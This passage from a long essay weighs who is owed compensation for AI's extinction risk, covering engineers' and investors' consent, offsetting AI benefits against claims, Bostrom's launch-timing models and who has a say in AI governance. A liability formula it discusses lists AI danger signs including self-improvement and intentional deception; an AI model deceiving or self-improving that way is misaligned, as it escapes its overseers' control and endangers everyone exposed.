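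Another plaintiff says she was harmed by her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her allegation that he used it to write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. He couldn't waive her rights by accepting the terms of service, just as the subscriber can't waive the girl's.

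### Employees who know the danger

Engineers know much more about the risk than subscribers do. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said developers believed their technology "could cause human extinction". He was speaking personally, and added that commercial pressure was one reason they kept developing it.

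Engineers are also free to leave, though it may be hard because they could be giving up a fortune. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) says that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic will soon be billionaires or worth tens of millions of dollars. Some of this money is now easy to reach. *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic let its staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading.

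Even so, a worker who knows about a danger and keeps working hasn't necessarily agreed to bear it. In 1891 Britain's House of Lords heard the case of a man named Smith, who drilled rock while a crane swung stones over his head. One of them fell on him. His employers said he had known about the danger and stayed, but the judges held that this didn't prove he had agreed to go without compensation. The engineer's argument is stronger than Smith's, because Smith could have escaped the stones by quitting, while the engineer can't escape the risk from AI that way.

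Employers often pay extra for dangerous work. The usual American rate is $960 a year for a one-in-10,000 chance of death, so they should pay about $96,000 a year for an extra 1% chance. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, the yearly risk is roughly 1%. Many AI engineers probably earn at least $96,000 more than they would elsewhere, so their employers may seem to have compensated them already.

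But employers pay extra for danger because workers could otherwise avoid it by taking a safer job. An engineer who leaves to open a bakery faces the same chance of extinction and probably earns much less. An AI company therefore doesn't need to pay its staff for that risk, and their high salaries presumably reflect scarce skills. (Someone who handles live viruses to test whether an AI system gives accurate instructions is different. That person could avoid an infection by working elsewhere, so extra pay would be ordinary danger money.)

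Even if an employment contract included $96,000 a year for the risk of extinction, the payment would settle only the engineer's own claim. The company would still owe the other people it puts at risk, just as a quarry that pays its blasters well still owes the villagers for their broken windows.

### Whether leaving would help

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of companies that build leading AI models published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By the next day, it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary.

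The letter is good evidence that they knew about the danger but poor evidence that they accepted it, since they were asking for help to reduce it. It also suggests why they hadn't stopped work. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do better if all slowed down but would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

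Some employees did leave that autumn. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

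An engineer who resigns barely improves their own safety, but the combined benefit to everyone else might be large. Suppose the engineer's work adds one in a billion to each person's risk of death. If a statistical life is valued at $2.5 million, the extra safety from quitting is worth a quarter of a cent to the engineer and about $21 million to all 8.3 billion people combined. If a replacement does nine-tenths of the same work, the total falls to about $2 million.

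Some engineers stay because they think they are making AI safer. If one of them lowers everyone's risk by one in a billion, following Bengio's advice would cost the world about $21 million. The calculation changes if the company uses that engineer's safety work to justify moving faster. Employees may find it hard to tell which is happening, and those with unsold shares have a financial reason to believe that their work reduces the risk.

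### What investors accept

Companies that sell shares to the American public must first warn buyers about the risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's warnings fill 93 of its filing's 335 pages. Anthropic warns that advanced AI systems, without enough safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company acknowledges that people inside it share this concern, and warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports a further warning that the models' abilities may advance faster than the company's safety measures.

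An investor who has read Anthropic's S-1 can't claim to have had no warning, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

Brian Mulberry, a market strategist whom Ortutay quotes, says such warnings let people decide whether to take part. This is true of the financial risk. Someone who buys a $100 share and loses the money has no complaint if the warnings were honest. But as The State of AI points out, these warnings exist to tell investors that they might lose money. Someone who reads about extinction and decides not to buy the share is in as much danger as someone who buys it. Buying the share therefore waives a claim to the $100 but not a claim for being exposed to that danger.

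Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers harms to other people only to the extent that they might hurt Anthropic. Chakravorti wants the company to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" for everyone who isn't an investor. Such a statement would help the girl's parents understand the danger, but it wouldn't make her exposure voluntary.

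Investors can also add to the danger, depending on whose shares they buy. Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Money for new shares goes to the company, which can spend it on more powerful models. Earlier investors who sell their shares in the offering receive the money for those shares, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. Someone who later buys a share on the stock exchange also pays another investor. Such purchases may keep the share price up and make it easier for the company to raise money again, but their effect is much less direct.

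### Whether people should profit from raising the risk

Founders and early investors made the largest contributions and may get the largest rewards. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, objected that Bostrom's plan for open global investment seemed to legitimise giving these people enormous returns, or even extra influence over the far future. Dai thinks they have made humanity's prospects worse by increasing existential risk, and found such rewards unfair and a bad incentive.

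Bostrom replied by asking why AI should have a different standard from the rest of the economy, where pay has little to do with whether someone raises or lowers existential risk. He thought there should be a presumption against retroactively taking money from people who had invested their money or time under the existing rules, and that praise and blame might be a better response to what they did. He also said his plan allowed for higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on income or capital gains above $1 trillion, so long as rates didn't approach 100%.

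Bostrom is right that people need to be able to rely on rules, but this is a weaker defence for someone who invested in late 2026 after reading about existential risk in the prospectus. Anthropic also disclosed in its filing that it must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, so investors have little reason to be surprised if it pays some of those people. Compensation is also different from confiscation, since courts regularly make companies pay for past injuries. Bostrom's example tax would take nothing from an investor who made $100 billion, though he offered the figures only as an illustration.

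Governments could avoid the problem of retroactivity by announcing a liability rule now. Robin Hanson has suggested one for certain harms involving AI, under which the damages would be

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, and policymakers choose *M* and *F*, with *F* greater than 1. *N* is how many of eight listed danger signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception and negligent monitoring by the owner. If the harm is $10 million, *M* is $1 million, *F* is 2 and three danger signs contributed, the company owes $88 million. Investors would know in advance that a near miss could be ruinous, and they could invest elsewhere.

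### Savers who never chose the shares

Many people will soon own part of Anthropic without having decided to. Americans' retirement accounts increasingly rely on funds that copy a stock index, whatever is in it (Choe, 2026, *You can ignore AI giants like SpaceX, but your 401(k) won't*). Nasdaq has changed its rules so that some huge companies can join its Nasdaq-100 index after only 15 trading days. Anthropic will join on December 21, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

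Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) says that products with more than $800 billion in assets track the Nasdaq-100. If they buy $6 billion of Anthropic's shares, about 0.75% of their assets, a saver with $100,000 in one of them would own about $750 of Anthropic.

Suppose the subscriber is also that saver. The subscriber could move the money, but many workplace pensions offer only a short list of funds, and few people check what each one holds. If a compensation fund halved every shareholder's claim, the subscriber would lose $12,500 of a $25,000 claim because of a $750 investment that somebody else picked.

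Like a national dividend, these pension holdings may make AI companies harder to regulate. *Your 401(k) Is Propping Up the AI Bubble* (Lee, 2026) argues this about big technology companies in general. This effect is a reason to worry about how pensions invest, but it doesn't mean the savers accepted the risk.

### Losing a claim and owing a contribution

People may lose the right to compensation for a risk they accept, and may owe money to others if they impose a risk on them. They can accept a risk without imposing one, or the reverse. Murphy accepted the risk of falling and endangered nobody else. A drunk driver endangers passengers who don't know he has been drinking, whether or not he accepts the danger to himself.

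Consent comes in degrees, so a fund could use a graded discount:

Payment = claim × (1 − *k* × *a* × *m*)

Here *k* is how well the person understood the risk, *a* is the fraction of the risk they could have avoided by refusing, and *m* is how closely the risk they accepted matches the one they are claiming for. Each runs from 0 to 1. We multiply them because consent needs all three, so if any is zero, there is no discount. The scores below are invented.

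| Claimant and risk | Knowledge (*k*) | Avoidable fraction (*a*) | Match (*m*) | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor, fall in the share price | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Subscriber, fine after a chatbot's mistake | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Pension saver, fall in the share price | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 15% |
| Chief executive, extinction | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| Engineer, extinction | 1 | 0.0000001 | 1 | 0.00001% |
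| Subscriber, extinction | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The chief executive's score assumes that stopping the company's work would remove a tenth of the total risk. Control over a company can be very unequal. Under Anthropic's filing, the founders have a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while the special class of shares for other employees carries votes on only a few.

On a $25,000 claim, the engineer's discount is a quarter of a cent. Many people will reasonably feel that this is far too little for someone who helped build the thing that might kill us, but that reaction is about the engineer's contribution to the danger, not consent to it. A fund that responded by treating all work on AI as full consent would take away each worker's $25,000, with some strange results.

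Neither the engineer who added $21 million of risk to the world nor the chief executive would lose more than $25,000. A researcher who had made everybody safer would also lose $25,000, as would a Kenyan content moderator of the kind Chakravorti mentions, who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic material for an AI system. The moderator may have known nothing about the risk of extinction and earned very little, and $25,000 is a much bigger loss for someone on a low income.

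A better scheme would pay all of these people for their exposure and charge them separately for what they added to the danger. The engineer might then receive $25,000 and owe much more. In practice, charging the company would be simplest, because nobody can measure one engineer's effect on the risk of extinction. Employees and investors who still held shares would bear part of the cost through a lower share price. Those who had already sold would bear none of it unless their past gains were also taxed. But if the company had paid for the whole risk, charging its former engineers for their part would collect the same debt twice.

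## Whether benefits from AI reduce a claim

AI companies could argue that they also benefit the people they endanger. A subscriber uses a chatbot to write letters, and a child may one day take a medicine that AI helped discover. Subtracting the value of such benefits from a compensation fund's payments is called set-off. The fund can check what people have already received, but not what they would receive if everything went well.

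### The rule in American courts

In American tort law, a benefit reduces damages only if it results from the same wrongful act as the harm and serves the same interest, and the reduction must be fair. *Offsetting Benefits* (Porat and Posner, 2014) takes this rule and several examples from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. In one, a surgeon who has permission only to examine a patient's ear operates on it. The operation hurts but spares the patient later pain, so a court may subtract the pain avoided from the pain caused. In another, someone falsely calls a soft-drink seller a murderer, and the publicity increases sales. The extra income doesn't reduce the damages for harm to the seller's reputation.

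By analogy, a chatbot that saves the subscriber time does not offset a risk to the subscriber's life, but a medicine might. If an AI-designed antibiotic lowers the girl's chance of dying by 0.05 percentage points, a 1% risk becomes a net risk of 0.95%, and a $100,000 claim falls to $95,000.

Drug companies have used the rule in this way. In 2013 a federal court in Florida let Novartis present evidence of the harm a patient would have suffered without its drug. Bexis (2019), writing for lawyers who defend such companies, found only two rulings on the point, both favourable, and suggested that more defendants try it. But those patients had chosen to take the drug. The Restatement says that a wrongdoer may not force a benefit on someone and then take credit for it. (A replacement is in progress. The American Law Institute's *Torts* lists a new section on offsetting benefits, which the institute's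 members approved in 2023.)

Today's chatbots also probably don't result from the dangerous act. Most of the danger comes from building far more capable successors, so a company could stop at its current models and offer the same chatbots with much less risk. The company might reply that subscriptions pay for the successors, but then the chatbots would be helping to cause the danger rather than being a benefit of it.

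Courts also generally don't deduct third parties' gifts from what a defendant owes. After a fire destroyed a synagogue, donors gave $20 million to help rebuild it, and the defendant wanted its liability reduced, but the case settled. If a charity gives the girl a tablet with an AI tutor, the companies that endanger her still owe her the same amount.

### Gifts nobody asked for

Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man who wants to share his gold with the people of a nearby island. He can't hand it over in person, so he drops bars worth $5 million each from a plane, taking care not to hit anyone. One of them breaks a man's arm. The injured man is better off overall and may even be glad it happened. Shiffrin thinks he still has a grievance and may be owed an apology and compensation for the arm, without having to give back the gold.

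Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a rescuer who breaks someone's arm while pulling them out of the water, and observe that the person who nearly drowned shouldn't demand compensation. According to Shiffrin, this case differs from the gold because the rescuer prevented a greater harm, while the gold only made somebody richer. We may sometimes hurt people without asking in order to save them from something worse, but not to give them an extra benefit. A free AI tutor is like the gold, while a vaccine during a deadly epidemic is more like the rescue.

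Nozick objected to charging people for benefits they never requested. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records and telling stories. Even if you have enjoyed listening from your window, Nozick thinks you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, just as you don't have to pay for books that someone throws into your house.

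Set-off also charges claimants for the benefit. If a company owes the girl $100,000 and deducts $5,000 for a tutor that her family never asked for, she has in effect bought the tutor for $5,000. The subscriber did ask for the chatbot but has already paid for it, so set-off would charge them again. Similarly, a baker who runs over a customer's foot can't reduce the damages because the customer enjoyed his bread.

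The opposing argument appeals to mutual advantage. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls, whom Nozick was answering, held that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should bear a fair share of its burdens. If a village builds a sea wall, for example, a family that refuses to contribute still stays dry. *Private Production of Public Goods* (Porat, 2009) proposes sometimes making people pay for benefits they didn't request, because more people would then provide things like sea walls.

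Porat and Posner apply similar reasoning to damages. They think it is often right for a court to measure both the harm and the benefit and award the difference, because the two sides in an accident usually can't bargain beforehand. A painter who paints your house without permission, by contrast, can't charge you, because he could have asked first. If an act does someone 100 of harm and 80 of good, the net harm is 20, and making the wrongdoer pay 100 discourages such acts too much. Porat and Posner therefore reject the rule that the benefit must concern the same interest as the harm.

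This is a serious argument for crediting AI companies for scientific discoveries, which can help everyone and are hard to sell separately to each person. It is weaker for chatbots, because companies can and do charge for them. It also depends on the claimant gaining something, and so far the girl has gained very little.

### What AI services are worth to users

We can at least estimate the subscriber's gain. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 American users in March. They asked each one whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum from $1 to $500. They estimate that the average user would want $124.50, but that half of users would settle for about $11.40 or less.

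These gains are net of what people pay, because someone who gave up a subscription would also save its price. Across 115 million users, they total $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a newer total of $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, as the value per user fell slightly.

The average user gains $124.50 a month, or $1,494 a year, and would need 67 years to gain $100,000, Jones's price for a 1% risk of death. The median user gains about $137 a year and would need 731 years. So even if courts and philosophers are wrong to resist set-off, the benefits of chatbots would only slightly reduce most people's claims at that level of risk.

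Set-off should matter more to someone who thinks AI is fairly safe than to someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% risk. At the same price, a 0.1% risk is worth $10,000, and the average user would gain that much in less than seven years.

The estimates may be too low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cap the value of a month of AI use at $500, although 12% of users refused to give up AI for a month for that sum. People might also want more than twelve times the monthly amount to give it up for a year. The survey also leaves out the value of scientific discoveries.

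These estimates may also be too high. The questions were hypothetical, and each person was asked to give up AI while everyone else kept it. A freelance translator might demand $500 because her competitors would take her clients. If nobody had AI, she might be no worse off, so part of the $500 reflects a problem that AI created.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The hoped-for benefits are far larger. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive and asks how much risk would be worth accepting for their sake.

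In the simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If all goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If all goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of that, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

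Most of that 97% comes from years in the very distant future. Bostrom also tries models in which people value later years less, commonly by 3% a year. With that discount, the limit for choosing between launching now and never launching falls to about 44%. We can do the same calculation for two of the claimants, assuming that without superintelligence the girl would live 70 more years and the subscriber 12.

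| If superintelligence goes well | Highest risk worth accepting: girl | Average person | Subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 31% | 44% | 73% |
| 20 extra years | 22% | 33% | 63% |

The subscriber should accept more risk because they have less to lose. Old and sick people are also less likely to live until a safer launch. Poor people have more to gain if AI makes life much better, and they tend to die younger. Bostrom adds that if policymakers gave extra weight to the worst-off, they would have a reason to launch sooner.

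The more cautious models allow for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the answer is 19%. At a 19% risk, another year of work would cut the risk by a little under two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die while waiting, and most of them would have survived the launch. The wait is about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and there is no wait if it starts at 10%.

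If safety work halves the risk every year, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to about 3.4%, which takes a year and a half if it starts at 10%. Caring less about later years usually lengthens the wait, as does valuing each extra year of life a little less than the one before. In another version of the calculation, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to test. The best plan is then often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

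### What the models leave out

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it does not address consent and ignores most of what people want. Many people care about their descendants and the future of humanity, and would never accept a large chance of everyone's death in exchange for a thousand more years of life. Häggström calls it paternalism to say that they are confused about their own interests. Other critics point out that AI might produce a lasting tyranny worse than death, and that medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence.

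Bostrom has replied that he doesn't consider the paper's perspective the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it is useful to work out what one part of a complicated view implies, as he did in earlier papers that gave great weight to future generations. He argues that people's desire for a later launch for their grandchildren's sake roughly balances their desire for an earlier one for their parents' sake. He agrees that progress against ageing would be a reason to wait longer. He also writes in the paper that its models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

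That is a reasonable defence of a theoretical paper, but it means a company can't use the paper to show that it owes the girl nothing. The models leave out consent, and Bostrom also sets aside the question of which countries and people would benefit.

The comparison with surgery helps the girl, because doctors need permission to operate. Porat and Posner describe a Californian whose stomach operation cured an ulcer but caused a bone disease. Her surgeon hadn't told her about some of the risks, and the court held that she could claim for the resulting harm. Other courts have refused such claims. The Restatement takes a middle position in another example, where a surgeon operates on one eye without consent and blinds it. The operation is still a wrong, but the surgeon may reduce the damages by showing that the patient would otherwise have lost the other eye.

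Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without asking because the patient can't answer. This exception doesn't cover a subscriber dying of cancer, for whom superintelligence might seem like emergency treatment, because the subscriber can answer, and the girl's parents could answer for her. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers before trying to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car.

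Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. A majority's consent might justify a launch, but it wouldn't cancel the claims of those who voted no, just as patients on a ward can't vote away another patient's right to refuse an operation.

### When the benefit may never arrive

If a fund subtracted hoped-for benefits at their expected value, almost every claim would fall to zero, and any company could eliminate what it owed with an optimistic enough forecast. If 40 years of life are worth $10 million, one year is worth $250,000, and another 1,360 years would be worth $340 million. A one-in-3,400 chance of gaining those years would cancel a $100,000 claim.

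The girl's benefit also depends on her chance of receiving the treatment. Suppose that if superintelligence succeeds, she has only a one-in-ten chance of getting it and otherwise lives her normal 70 years. With later years discounted at 3%, the highest risk worth accepting for her falls from 31% to about 4%. If the real risk is 10%, the launch is a bad gamble for her, though it may be an excellent one for somebody who can pay for the treatment.

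A binding promise of treatment would be worth much more to her than a hope of it, but she would need to be able to enforce it from Azerbaijan, and the company would need to be able to keep it. Even then, it would compensate her for the risk of death only if she survived.

The fund could instead pay the girl $100,000 now, and the company could recover some of it if it later gave her a treatment that added decades to her life. Porat and Posner suggest something similar for a damaged house that is worth $1 million more after repairs. The owner may not have $1 million to spare, so the wrongdoer could have a claim on the house that the owner pays only when selling it. If the company charged the girl for the treatment, only her gain above the price should count. She might still object, as Nozick would, to repaying anything for a treatment she had not requested, so the company should get her agreement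 first.

### Charging people for the average benefit

A fund that used set-off would have to decide whether to subtract what each person gained or what people gained on average. In the March survey, the 115 million American users were a little over half of the 206 million adults under 65. Divided among all those adults, the $172 billion comes to about $835 each per year. The table shows how set-off would affect a $100,000 claim after ten years at the March values.

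| Person | Own benefit over ten years | Claim after subtracting own benefit | Claim after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-user | $0 | $100,000 | $91,650 |
| Median user | $1,370 | $98,630 | $91,650 |
| User with the average gain | $14,940 | $85,060 | $91,650 |
| User who would refuse $500 a month | More than $60,000 | Less than $40,000 | $91,650 |

Subtracting the average benefit from every claim reduces each non-user's compensation by $8,350. Together, the 91 million non-users lose about $76 billion for each year of benefits. The median user also loses about six times what they gained from AI. The relatively few people who value AI most do best.

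The effect could be much worse for the girl. If the fund priced her risk by Azerbaijan's income, her claim would be only $11,290. Subtracting the American average of $8,350 would remove almost three-quarters of it, even though she has never used an AI system.

Subtracting an average gain is more practical than subtracting each person's own gain. To do the latter, the fund would have to find out how much each person uses AI and what it is worth to them, and people would have a reason to hide their use or say it was worthless. Porat and Posner discuss a similar problem with widows, who might put off remarrying until after a trial if a new husband's support would reduce their damages. One answer they consider is a fixed deduction that applies whether or not the widow remarries.

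A fixed deduction for the benefits of AI could apply only to people with paid accounts, which would exempt the girl. But it would still take too much from light users unless it was small, and a small deduction might not be worth administering.

Averages are more defensible when deciding whether a project is worthwhile overall. If AI harms the girl by 100 and benefits the subscriber by 80, the net harm is 20, but the girl is still 100 worse off. Porat and Posner's general solution is for the wrongdoer to pay the victim 100 and recover 80 from the person who benefited. An AI company could recover the 80 without going to court, by raising the subscription price.

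## Whether people without a say are owed more

Subtracting benefits would reduce what the girl is owed, but she might be owed more because she has no say. Nobody asked her parents whether AI was worth the risk, and they can't vote out the people taking that risk.

Suppose a stranger takes your bicycle without asking and leaves its full price in cash. You are no poorer, but you can still object that you weren't asked. A fund might pay people without a say in AI development extra for this kind of complaint, on the grounds that developers went ahead without even collective consent, that people without influence can't protect themselves, or that holding unchecked power over someone's safety is itself a wrong.

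### Power over other people's safety

In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing there, and slashed their tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose family complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of a "beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that the company dominated these residents. On this view, one party dominates another when it can interfere with the other at will and with impunity. Companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona because the rules were looser, and no law required them to consult residents.

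Someone with power over others can dominate them without using it. An enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. By the same reasoning, a careful AI company dominates the people it could harm if nobody can stop it from becoming careless.

One objection is that someone who throws a frisbee in a park also endangers strangers without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this counts slightly against throwing the frisbee, but that the benefits can outweigh it. They doubt that the benefits of driverless cars outweigh the complaint in Chandler.

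If they are right, the girl has a complaint that doesn't grow in proportion to the risk. Suppose two companies impose risks of 1% and 10% on her, and nobody can stop either of them. Her claim for the risk is ten times larger against the second company, but both have much the same power over her. Maheshwari and Nyholm also point out that people can still be dominated after they have been compensated. They suggest giving people a role in the decisions, so that they can object and hold the company to account.

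### Asking everyone

Hansson considers what would happen if every risk required the consent of each person exposed to it, as surgery requires the patient's. You could stop me from driving in your town, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". Even if all but one person in a million agreed to the risk from AI, any one of the remaining 8,300 people could forbid it.

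Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson objects that even then, people might follow different rules about risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for advanced AI, while a more cautious person might refuse a one-in-a-million chance.

Even Aaronson's answer wouldn't settle much, because companies keep releasing new models. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them, and someone who agreed to the first release hasn't agreed to the combined risk.

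Häggström wants consent from a majority rather than from everyone. That would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood the risk. In August 2025 he found that neither condition held.

Even a perfect American election on AI risk would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) observes that people in one country can experience another country's democratic decision as tyranny. Sometimes a country's own voters have no say either. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but recommended further work, and the test went ahead. The project was secret, so American voters had no say in whether to take that risk.

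The girl's lack of consent doesn't necessarily make her claim larger. The companies owe her the full price of the risk partly because she never agreed to bear it, so a fund that raised the price for lack of consent would count the same fact twice. She would still have the bicycle owner's complaint, but that is about how the companies treated her, not the size of the risk.

### A vote for everyone affected

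In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas cools the earth by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from an enormous gun. Some countries gain and others get worse storms, so one of them sends soldiers to stop him. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) uses the story to introduce the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. By this principle, everyone in the world should have a say in whether the gun is used.

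Robert Goodin has defended a very broad version of the all-affected principle, because we often can't tell whom a decision will affect until someone has made it. Suppose a government is deciding whether to let a company train a dangerous model. The girl is in danger if it says yes, and a patient may miss a cure if it says no. Both have something at stake, so the vote should include everyone whom any possible decision could affect. Goodin accepts that this means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world" (quoted in Lagerspetz 2015, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*).

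That sounds absurd for parking rules in Baku, but much less so for a risk of human extinction, which affects everybody. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues that countries once had good reason to let only their own residents vote, because people mostly affected their neighbours. Governments and companies now affect people much farther away, so he thinks those people should have a vote too.

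*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that such arguments don't explain clearly enough what is wrong with being affected. A baker who opens a better shop affects the existing baker without wronging him. The girl can answer this objection more easily than most people because she faces a risk of death.

Lagerspetz raises a more practical problem, which is that the principle doesn't specify which smaller group should vote if the whole world can't. Twenty governments could still agree among themselves to leave the girl in danger, even though they might seem closer to the ideal than one.

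In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin admits that giving everyone a vote isn't feasible. One alternative he considers is international law that would compensate outsiders for what other countries' decisions do to them. This is probably the best argument for paying people because they lack a vote. But it doesn't show that the girl should get more, since it supports paying people for the effects of a decision, and her ordinary claim for risk already covers those.

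### Who has influence now

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, reports that seven countries belonged to all seven of the non-UN international AI initiatives it examined, while 118 belonged to none.

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
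| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

The seven countries are the members of the G7. Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* replies that it makes sense for them to lead, because AI has advanced furthest there. But China, which builds some of the world's best systems, isn't one of them. One of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so countries outside the G7 were unlikely to belong to all seven initiatives.

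Belonging to an initiative also doesn't give a country much power. Azerbaijan probably isn't among the 118, because it is a member of the Council of Europe, whose AI treaty is on the list, but the girl's parents still can't influence what a company in San Francisco builds.

The UN has since created two bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, meant to give all 193 member states a central role in making the rules, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and produced a proposal to link existing initiatives. Chatham House judges in *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) that this can't bind the United States or China. Costa Rica suggested a more modest goal for 2027, which could include shared terms and compatible ways of reporting incidents. That might help Azerbaijan's government learn about an accident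 sooner, but it wouldn't enable the government to prevent one.

At another UN summit that week, somebody asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how poorer countries could get real power and not just "a performative seat at the table". *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that she first conceded that the UN is only the sum of its members.

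Companies and a few governments still make most of the important decisions about AI. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, but the law firm Arnold & Porter describes its commitments as voluntary. In November, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain wants the G20, which doesn't include Azerbaijan, to agree in 2027 that humans must keep control of AI.

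### Who counts as voiceless

The subscriber can vote in the United States, but a single vote gives very little protection. Suppose it has a one-in-60-million chance of deciding a presidential election, and one candidate would cut everyone's risk of death by a full percentage point, a reduction worth $25,000 to each person. The extra safety from that vote is then worth about a twenty-fourth of a cent to the subscriber and about $3.5 million to the whole world.

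Giving one member of the girl's family an American vote would therefore gain them almost nothing. Their much larger loss comes from American politicians having little reason to care about people outside the United States, because nearly all of them lack a vote there. A fund that tried to price the missing vote would reach very different amounts depending on whether it valued one vote or eight billion.

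Children are a harder case for a supplement, because an eight-year-old can't vote in any country. If everyone without a say gets more, a girl in Ohio should get as much extra as the girl in Azerbaijan. One could reply that the American girl's parents can vote on her behalf, but then the extra money is for having parents without a say, and an orphan in Ohio might deserve it too. Maheshwari and Nyholm grant that the concept of domination applies poorly to small children, since the theory they use is about how adults should treat one another. They think endangering children is wrong for other reasons, such as a duty of care.

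The girl, though, may not grow up in time to vote. She turns 18 in 2036, when the decade in Hubinger's estimate ends, and the worst could happen before then.

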